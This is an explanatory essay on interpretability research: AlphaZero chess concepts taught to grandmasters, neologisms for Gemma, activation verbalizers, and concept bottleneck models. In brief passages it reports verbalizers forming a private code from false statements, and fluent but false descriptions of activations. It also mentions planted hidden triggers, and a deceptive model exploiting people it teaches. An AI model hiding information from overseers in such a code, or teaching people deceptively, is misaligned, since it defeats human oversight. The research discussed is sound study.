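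Schut and colleagues tested the extraction method on familiar concepts, using labeled positions, and found that it recovered them from fairly little data. They had no labels for the new candidate concepts, so they needed other ways to tell a useful concept from a meaningless vector.

### Testing candidates on a student network

The team first filtered the concepts by teachability, meaning whether examples of a concept help a learner with new cases of it. The examples, called prototypes, were positions, taken from other games, where the same vector scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. The learner was a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through training. It needed general chess skill but not the concept, so the team used the latest copy that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

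They trained this student on some of the prototypes, adjusting its weights to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the finished AlphaZero. They then counted how often the two chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen. Because a student could improve just by imitating a stronger player, they trained another on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if the student trained on its prototypes improved more than the one trained on random positions.

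For the concepts plotted in the paper, the advantage was large. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But students trained on prototypes also did better than the control students when tested on random positions. So part of the benefit seems to come from prototypes being unusually instructive in general, perhaps because they are harder, rather than from the concept they share.

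This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the requirement that the student agree with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time. A candidate could presumably fail because the available students already played its positions too well, so the figure is not the share of concepts that students failed to learn.

### Testing whether a concept is new

The second filter was for novelty. The team first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network and did the same with positions from grandmasters' games. It then calculated the rank of each set of representations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe all the points in the set. In the toy language model with directions for cats, dogs and questions, a collection of sentences about cats, some of them questions, has rank 2. Adding sentences about dogs raises the rank to 3.

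At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions had ranks of 728 and 730, so by this measure the extra directions don't come from AlphaZero reaching a wider range of boards. Schut and colleagues take the result as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

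It is fairly weak evidence. A direction can be independent of the others without being useful, and the comparison assumes that grandmasters' games show what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky with little time on the clock. The comparison also processed the human games with a network trained only on AlphaZero's games, and that network may draw finer distinctions among positions like those it was trained on.

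The team scored each concept by approximating its vector twice, first from the main directions in the human games and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the first error minus the second, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's directions approximate the concept better. Suppose the concept is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The closest approximation is (0.6, 0) using the human direction, with a squared error of 0.64, and (0, 0.8) using AlphaZero's, with a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

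A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions the team tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would survive the first filter and 175 the second. The test is relative, so a concept can pass even if it can be described nearly as well using human games as using AlphaZero's. The test may also have favored AlphaZero's games, because the candidates came from them, although it still rejected more than a quarter of the concepts.

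### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results don't show which score belongs to which player.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players chose a move for each position and wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they reviewed the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the repeats in the second phase, so each player saw only about 24 to 32 different positions.

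The researchers did not tell the players which puzzles belonged together or describe any of the concepts. This meant they did not have to put a new concept into words, and it resembles how strong players often train, by solving puzzles on a theme. But the players had to work out three or four unnamed concepts from a mixed batch of 12 to 16 puzzles.

All four scored higher in the last phase than in the first:

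| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, reports a final score of 44% for the fourth player, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists 15 puzzles but still gives the gain as 6 percentage points. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

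Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. On one of the eight, a grandmaster went from no correct answers out of four to two out of four. In one of the puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual principles. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. The resulting position differs only in the pawn's move to h6, which leaves Black's king slightly weaker.

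A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for only a bishop and a knight. Players count a queen as nine points and the other two pieces together as six, so this looks like a bad trade. White is better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is on h7.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice. The pawn stands in front of White's own king, where players normally leave it. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

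To see roughly how such a concept relates to familiar ones, the researchers drew a graph linking its vector to those of human concepts. It was linked to controlling space on White's side and to recapturing material. These links are reasonable hints, but a player could understand both ideas and still put the bishop on e3.

Less is public about the five concepts on which nobody improved. Schut and colleagues have released all the puzzles but, for privacy, not the players' individual answers. They say that uneven difficulty, concepts that are harder to teach, and overthinking could have affected the scores. With four puzzles per round, one unusually hard puzzle can turn an improvement into a tie.

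### Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. That is a sizeable improvement for players already among the best in the world, but it amounts to 11 more correct answers, and five of those came from one player who had solved none before and so could not have done worse.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times its standard error. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, which is still suggestive but much less secure. Even this calculation treats the concepts as independent, although each player contributed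 three or four of them. Schut and colleagues ask readers to see the result only as a proof of concept.

A bigger weakness is the lack of a human control group. The team trained some student networks on random positions to find out how much of the improvement came from the concept, but did nothing similar with the grandmasters. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions to any hard positions, a strong player might start to look for quiet moves, odd retreats and sacrifices with no immediate benefit, and would then find more of AlphaZero's moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles could have primed the players in this way, but reply that such players look for non-obvious ideas all the time and are probably harder to prime than most. That may be so, but some student networks improved on random positions after studying prototypes,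 which gives some reason to expect a general effect in people too.

The natural control would be to show some players random positions from AlphaZero's games during the second phase, then test everyone on the same concept puzzles. This would need more than four players, which would be difficult because there are few world champions to recruit. Researchers could get a partial control by also testing each player on a concept they had not been taught.

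Another problem is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and only indirectly the quality of play. A grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength would have received no credit. This could easily have happened, because the concepts came from positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose a different move. The study dropped lines with similar ratings, which should have removed the closest cases. It would be fairer to use an independent chess program to measure how much worse each answer was than the best move.

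The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt, about whether the players lacked the concepts at all. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is an old idea. It succeeds in the bishop puzzle because of a queen sacrifice several moves later that works only with the pawn on h6. The blogger thinks people often know the concept and spot it in the position but miss one critical move in the variations, or struggle to weigh one good idea against another. If so, the grandmasters' mistakes would show that AlphaZero calculates better than they do, as does the chess program that wins by counting pieces through millions of continuations.

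This objection explains the low scores in the first phase better than the rise in the last, because nobody gets much better at calculating by studying 12 positions. If the gain is real, the players probably learned something about which moves are worth calculating, such as that a provocation which seems to waste time might be worth following for five more moves. Under the definition used here, this would be a new concept if it helped with new positions of one recognisable kind, and a better habit if it helped equally everywhere. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it had no puzzles from outside the taught concepts.

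Schut and colleagues also think that the novelty often lies in when AlphaZero applies an idea and what it combines the idea with. In one example, Black's king looks exposed, and most players would press the attack on that side with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and starts shifting its pieces to the other side of the board. Players know how to do this, but few would consider it when an attack seems to be going well. People learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position, while AlphaZero formed its own associations and puts less weight on material than people do.

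The concepts in this study may be mostly new combinations of familiar parts, or familiar ideas applied in new situations. If so, they should be among the easiest to teach, because the learner already knows the parts. The grandmasters' success would then be weak evidence that people can learn concepts built from parts they lack. But many valuable discoveries are combinations, and world champions had missed these after a lifetime of study.

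### Replications and extensions

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the grandmaster experiment. It would be hard to repeat exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, is the obvious substitute. Few researchers work on this kind of question. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 lines of chess research published since 2023 and found much less on explanation and human–AI collaboration than on judging positions and choosing moves.

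*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest extension of this work, though it uses only the extraction method and doesn't teach people the concepts. It fitted similar sparse vectors to a network that plays at grandmaster level without search, looking for six human concepts such as knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). The vectors detected these concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65% by layer 15 of 18.

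Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers "think like aliens". The drop supports the decision to search AlphaZero's late layers for unfamiliar concepts. But a concept can become harder to read for other reasons. For example, a layer close to the output may keep only the information used to pick a move. Their most flexible probe could in principle find more complicated patterns than the sparse vectors, but it did worse on nearly everything. This suggests that the probes had too little data, so a low score is poor evidence that a concept is missing.

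The team also tested positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings don't help. Vectors fitted to ordinary chess recognised knight outposts 84% of the time in ordinary positions and 72% in Chess960. An outpost is the same in both games, so either the network's version of the concept or the fitted vector depends partly on the usual set-up. The AlphaZero study has no comparable test, so it is unclear whether the grandmasters could apply what they learned in positions that look different from the puzzles.

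Other researchers try to explain a network's moves in words without examining its internals. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) turned programs' strategies into written descriptions. They found that these could help human players, but descriptions made only of concepts had limitations. Press and Golubev ask language models to write a rule that is true of positions after a strong move and false after a weaker one, then test it on positions the models have not seen. Some of the test positions follow the strong move but lose the advantage later, which exposes rules that depend on an irrelevant detail. One such rule, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated one set of examples perfectly but failed on these positions.

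A rule's score is its accuracy on whichever of the three groups of test positions it handles worst. When models wrote rules directly from the examples, average scores ranged from 3 to 17%. When they first built up a stock of rules that held across 200,000 positions, the best average was 29.6%, which is clearly better but still below the 35% or so expected from tossing a coin for every position. That comparison is a little harsh, because a real rule tends to give the same answer on similar positions, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores zero. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations built from the stock of rules 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference.

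The models build these rules from ideas that chess players already have, such as material, mobility and king safety, but sometimes combine them in strange ways. One rule counts only the pieces on the squares from c3 to f6 and requires a lead of two points there. A person could learn to apply it in a minute and could check it against thousands of games without trusting the model that proposed it. Such rules can't capture concepts in AlphaZero that have no short description in those terms, and these are the concepts Schut's team hoped to teach by example.

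## Describing machine concepts in words

Schut's team taught the grandmasters only with example puzzles. If the team had also described the concepts in words, the players could have discussed them and passed them on to people who had never seen the puzzles. AlphaZero cannot use language, but large language models can write about almost any subject, perhaps including what goes on inside them. Researchers have tried giving these models new words for unnamed concepts and have trained them to translate activations into English. They have also proposed that a model could teach its concepts in conversation.

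### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see understanding AI as a problem of communication, in which people need ways to refer to the machine's concepts and to convey their own. Because a familiar word can mislead, as with the sentiment neuron, they prefer to coin neologisms, new words that each stand for one concept. A good neologism is general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. As a first demonstration, they made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

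Naming a concept does not explain it. If the laboratory called feature 2306 "zorp", biologists would know no more about molecule 417 than before. Somebody has to learn what the word means, and it is easiest to teach it to the model first.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words for concepts to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model first looks up each word of its input in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word. The researchers added an entry to this table for the new word. They then ended ordinary questions with a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ is the new word, and paired each question with two answers, one that showed the concept and Gemma's usual one. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make the answers with the concept more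 probable. They used 2,100 examples for each word.

To see how well a word worked, they calculated how far it moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. If the new word brings the average down to 2, it closes 98% of the gap (40.9/41.7).

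The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. Training had included no definitions, yet Gemma described the word for wrong answers as marking "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They collected synonyms by asking Gemma for them. They also asked it twelve questions about each word and had a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into a longer description. To check the results, they used a method they call plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word in the request with the synonym or description and measuring Gemma's behaviour again.

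| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Figures above 100% mean that Gemma went further than the examples. Most single synonyms did even worse than their average suggests, because "statement", the first synonym for single-sentence answers, accounts for nearly half of the total. The other six average 15%.

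The long descriptions did much better, but a high score doesn't show that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers included an instruction for Gemma to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. Such a reply is certainly wrong, so the description gets the best score in the table whether or not it resembles the wrong answers in the training examples. The description for "like" may have scored well for a different reason. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" a lot while answering the questions, and that Gemini's summary reflected this.

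### A synonym that only machines understand

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. The researchers thought this odd, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. Its lack answer on how to make tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." They then tried Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

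Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on machines. Another is "unrivaled", which makes Gemma more flattering. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so the two may have learned the association from similar training data, and other companies' models might not share it.

People understand brevity and can learn in a few seconds that models take "lack" as a request for it, so "lack" isn't a machine-only concept. But the example exposes a gap in plug-in evaluation. Because only a machine reads the descriptions in this test, a description can pass and still mislead every person who reads it. To find out how much the descriptions convey to people, researchers would have to give them to people, which this study did not do.

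### Translating activations into English

Neologism learning needs a set of examples that show the concept, while an activation verbalizer starts from the activations themselves. The verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation from another model, usually in place of a word in its input, and writes about it in English.

Researchers trained the first verbalizers on questions with known answers. For example, they might give a model an instruction, record its activations during the conversation that followed, and train the verbalizer to state the instruction. This method requires someone to know the answer already, so it can't train the verbalizer on concepts that people lack. It can also make a verbalizer seem to read more from the activations than it does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks the descriptions added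 nothing to what the verbalizer could have worked out from the model's input.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two networks together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. The verbalizer receives more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

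This reward does not require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

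FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. After initial training on the summaries, the networks typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, the networks for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

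The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers untranslated.

### Whether the missing part is beyond English

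If only 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations can be reconstructed from the text, that doesn't show that English fails to express the rest.

Take four sentences in the toy language model from the first section: a question and a statement about a cat, and a question and a statement about a dog. The cat sentences have the activations (1.2, 1.6, 1) and (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the dog sentences have (−1.6, 1.2, 1) and (−1.6, 1.2, 0). Suppose the verbalizer names the animal but never mentions whether the sentence is a question. The reconstructor's best guess for the third number is then 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Each activation is at a squared distance of 2.25 from the mean, so

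FVE = 1 − 0.25/2.25 ≈ 0.89.

The missing 11% comes from whether the sentence is a question, which English can express in one word. The example also shows that FVE doesn't measure how many facts a description includes. The description left out one of the two facts about each sentence but lost only 11% of the score, because the animal accounts for most of the variation.

The score also depends on how skilled the two networks are and how much the verbalizer may write. Training raised the scores from about 0.35 to 0.7, although English did not change. Each description is limited to about 500 tokens (words or word fragments).

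In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that a verbalizer left out information it could have put into words. Dingeto created texts by filling in a template, so every fact in them was known and easy to state. In one set, probes read certain facts from the activations 55 to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time.

The verbalizer can even get no reward for useful information. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the best single guess is no better than before because left and right cancel out, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

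The score can also overstate what the English conveys, because the two networks might develop a private code. In Dingeto's artificial texts, this happened in all five runs with standard training. The verbalizer used false statements as signals, and a reconstructor trained separately could make little use of them. The Claude verbalizers show little sign of a private code. Their scores fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

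A score of 0.7 is therefore closer to a lower bound, because a short text can convey at least that much of the variation to a reader trained for the purpose. To find the limits of English, researchers would have to subtract the rebuilt activation from the original and study the remainder. A feature in the remainder would be a good candidate for something English cannot easily express if it affected the model's behaviour and if longer descriptions and better training still failed to capture it.

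Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a model might be unable to put some information into words even though other tools can detect it, such as a hidden trigger that somebody has planted to change the model's behaviour. Other research at Anthropic identified a set of representations that Claude can readily report, called the J-space, and found that most of what the model does makes no use of them. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced abilities. Nobody has shown that the processing outside the J-space involves concepts people lack.

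Verbalizers can at least reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, wording each question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen had failed to report, but this information wasn't hard to put into words, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

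### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

A description can read well and be enough to reconstruct the activation, yet still be false. Lek and colleagues checked four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the verbalizers' claims. For one passage about a singer whose real surname is Grizzell, the description gave three different names, including "Tracy Ellzell".

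The same descriptions were still informative enough that another language model, reading only them, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even the invented surname may have helped the reconstructor, since it looks a little like the real one.

The 75% figure probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. A model halfway through a couplet may already represent the rhyming word it is about to use. If the description mentions that word, Lek and colleagues count the claim as unsupported because the word has not yet appeared in the text.

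More training doesn't seem to fix the false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, and it rose in the three open models that Lek and colleagues retrained. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

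Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the problem to what the reward measures. They imagine a description that lists the words an activation responds to, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the word list alone, in which case the claim about breaking bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

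Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor as a stand-in for an ideal human reader. Given the true activation, the reconstructor preferred the right description to descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When Denamganaï made one claim in the right description false, the reconstructor preferred the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so it may have done no better than chance. All the altered claims were about the text, so a reader could check them against it, but readers can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way.

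Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their general themes, which are more reliable than the details. This difference in reliability is a serious problem for machine-only concepts, because an unfamiliar concept may well share its theme with a familiar one and differ only in the details. For example, a verbalizer might correctly describe feature 2306 as "proteins that bind toxins", but a biologist could still be unable to say why the feature picks out molecule 417 and not its neighbours.

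Verbalizers also learned to write from human text and then from Claude's summaries, so they will tend to describe an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, when they added and subtracted activations to form analogies in the style of "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. If a machine-only concept is a new combination of familiar parts, a description could similarly name the closest known result and leave out the combination. Protein models are also difficult to verbalize this way, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make their verbalizers from copies of the model under study, and a model trained only on proteins has not learned English.

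It is best to treat a description as a hypothesis and test its predictions, for example by changing the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such an experiment shows the activation affects the output, but point out that it doesn't settle whether "plan" or "belief" is the right word for it.

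### Learning through conversation

Even a correct description may not help a particular reader. A biochemist and a surgeon would need different explanations of feature 2306, and a written description can't be adjusted when one of them misunderstands it. Kim and colleagues therefore propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model teaches people about itself over a long conversation. The model tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next. In turn, the person comes to better understand how the model works.

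In one hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It chooses puzzles just beyond the player's ability, answers questions about them, and introduces a new concept step by step, which is help the grandmasters in the real experiment did not have.

To test whether a person has learned a concept, Kim and colleagues suggest asking the person to predict whether it applies to new inputs. Researchers then compare these predictions with the machine's classification, for instance whether a feature is active. If they can't compute that classification, they can measure whether the person gets better at a task that uses the concept, such as winning chess games.

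Suppose a biologist talks to a model about feature 2306 and then judges whether each of 100 new proteins activates it. Half of them do, so the biologist would get about 50 right by guessing. If they get 85 right, they have learned something that generalises, even if neither they nor the model can put it into words. If the model gave a fluent but false explanation, the score should stay near 50.

However, if all the proteins without the feature are obviously different from those with it, the biologist could score 85 by learning only the theme. The test should include proteins that fit the description but don't activate the feature, much like Denamganaï's descriptions with one false claim. It should also compare the biologist with others who spent the same time looking at examples without any conversation, because the examples alone might explain the score.

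Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't identify the causes of their own behavior, so a model may be unable to explain a concept that it uses well. They also acknowledge that every conversation goes differently, which makes experiments expensive and hard to repeat. They suggest using language models in place of people during development, but the "lack" example suggests that machines may learn from explanations that would mislead a person.

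The approach also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues consider other methods better suited to high-stakes cases in which a model may be deceptive. Verbalizers can have the same problem because, as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, the easiest way to make one is from the model being studied. That is a weakness if people suspect the model of plotting against them. Whether a model's reports are honest is a separate question from whether people share its concepts, but a dishonest model could exploit the fact that the people it is teaching can't yet judge the material.

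### Testing descriptions on unfamiliar concepts

People already had nearly all the concepts used in these experiments. The new words stood for things like brevity and flattery, and the tests of verbalizers involved topics, languages and secret words. Researchers choose familiar concepts because they need to know the right answer to grade a description. The results show that models can describe some of what they represent, but not that they can describe concepts people lack.

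In one test, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday concept of this property and would probably struggle to spot it by reading, but a computer can calculate it exactly. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples.

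That experiment measured whether Gemma could produce the answers, not whether anyone could learn to recognise them. To test whether words can teach people a concept they did not have before, researchers could ask Gemma to describe the word, give people the description, and have them pick which of two new answers Gemini gives a higher probability. The researchers would not need to know what the concept means first, because a computer can mark every choice.

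## Keeping models to human concepts

Teaching people a machine's concepts is slow, and the experiment with four grandmasters is weak evidence that it works. Engineers can instead build models that have to use concepts people already hold.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need knee surgery. If the model produces only a score, a patient with a low score has nothing specific to dispute. If the model must decide from a list of findings, such as a narrow joint or bone spurs, a doctor can look at the X-ray, notice a spur the model missed, and change the decision before anyone cancels the operation. The patient can also argue that the model gives spurs too little weight, and neither the doctor nor the patient has to learn a new concept.

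The case for constraining models to human concepts is strongest when a decision can't be undone. The laboratory can test molecule 417 on living cells and discard it if it fails, but the hospital can't both operate and not operate on the same patient and then compare the results. Some laws already assume that people can spot a model's mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability without actionability* that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

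### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions in two stages. One network estimates from the input how likely each concept on a human-written list is to be present. A second, usually very simple, network calculates the answer only from those estimates. Koh and colleagues, including Been Kim, established the design in 2020. Kim now argues for teaching people the concepts that such lists leave out. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the design with one of Koh's examples, a model that grades knee X-rays using findings such as the joint space and spurs on the thigh bone.

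To see how a correction works, suppose the second stage recommends surgery when

2 × (narrow joint) + 1.5 × (bone spurs) − 2

is above zero. The first stage gives a narrow joint a probability of 0.9 and bone spurs 0.1. The total is 1.8 + 0.15 − 2 = −0.05, so the model recommends against surgery. A doctor who can see a spur changes the 0.1 to 1. The total rises to 1.3 and the recommendation changes, without any retraining.

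Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether this helps people in two experiments with 705 participants. Each person classified ten items, which were either emails (legitimate or fraudulent) or photographs of sparrows (one of two species). The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about 80% of them, and gave different groups different amounts of help.

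| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the last three rows are not statistically significant. But seeing the concepts helped people avoid repeating the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

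About 35% of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the sparrow experiment, those who used the feature scored 86%, significantly better than people who saw only the answer, though they may also have been more careful. The group changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. Still, two thirds of the wrong concepts went uncorrected, even though the list had only six concepts.

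### Leakage

A correction makes sense only if the number labelled "bone spurs" contains information about bone spurs and nothing else. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call any other information in it leakage. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under the microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts.

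Suppose "high grade" is the only concept, the four kinds of patient below are equally common, and the biopsy image contains some faint trace of whether the cancer has spread. (The numbers and the treatment rule are invented.)

| Tumour | Has it spread? | Right treatment | Model's probability of "high grade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade | No | Surgery alone | 0.1 |
| Low grade | Yes | Chemotherapy | 0.4 |
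| High grade | No | Chemotherapy | 0.9 |
| High grade | Yes | Chemotherapy | 0.9 |

Rounding these probabilities gives the right grade every time, so the model seems to have learned the concept perfectly. But the second stage recommends chemotherapy whenever the probability is above 0.25, and it is right about all four patients. Somebody who knew only the true grade could be right about three at most. A value of 0.4 here means "low grade, but it has spread". A doctor who is sure that the second patient's tumour is low grade might change the 0.4 to 0, which is a more accurate value for the grade but stops the model from recommending chemotherapy to a patient who needs it.

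We can measure the leak in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The true grade supplies 0.31 bits about the right treatment and the model's number supplies 0.81, so half a bit has leaked. Parisini and colleagues base one of their two measures on this difference. The other covers leaks between concepts, for example if the number for "narrow joint" also reveals whether there are spurs.

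Leakage comes mostly from how engineers train the two stages. If they train both together, they minimise

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the answer),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With the usual measure of error, moving the second patient from 0.1 to 0.4 adds about 0.41λ to the total. It also lets the second stage tell the two low-grade patients apart, which saves up to 1.39. The leak therefore pays for any λ below about 3.4, and a smaller shift could pay at higher values. In a simulation with two concepts, where the right answer was "yes" if either was present, Parisini and colleagues set λ to 0.01. The number for the first concept then followed the answer more closely than it followed the concept.

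Engineers can prevent this by training the two stages separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1. In the cancer example, 0.4 becomes 0 and the leak disappears, but the model is then right about only three patients in four.

### Side channels and the cost in accuracy

The loss in accuracy can be much larger on real data. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained models to identify bird species from photographs using only 22 concepts. A bottleneck model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.3% with a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers that the second stage could also use, and the model detected the named concepts about as well as before.

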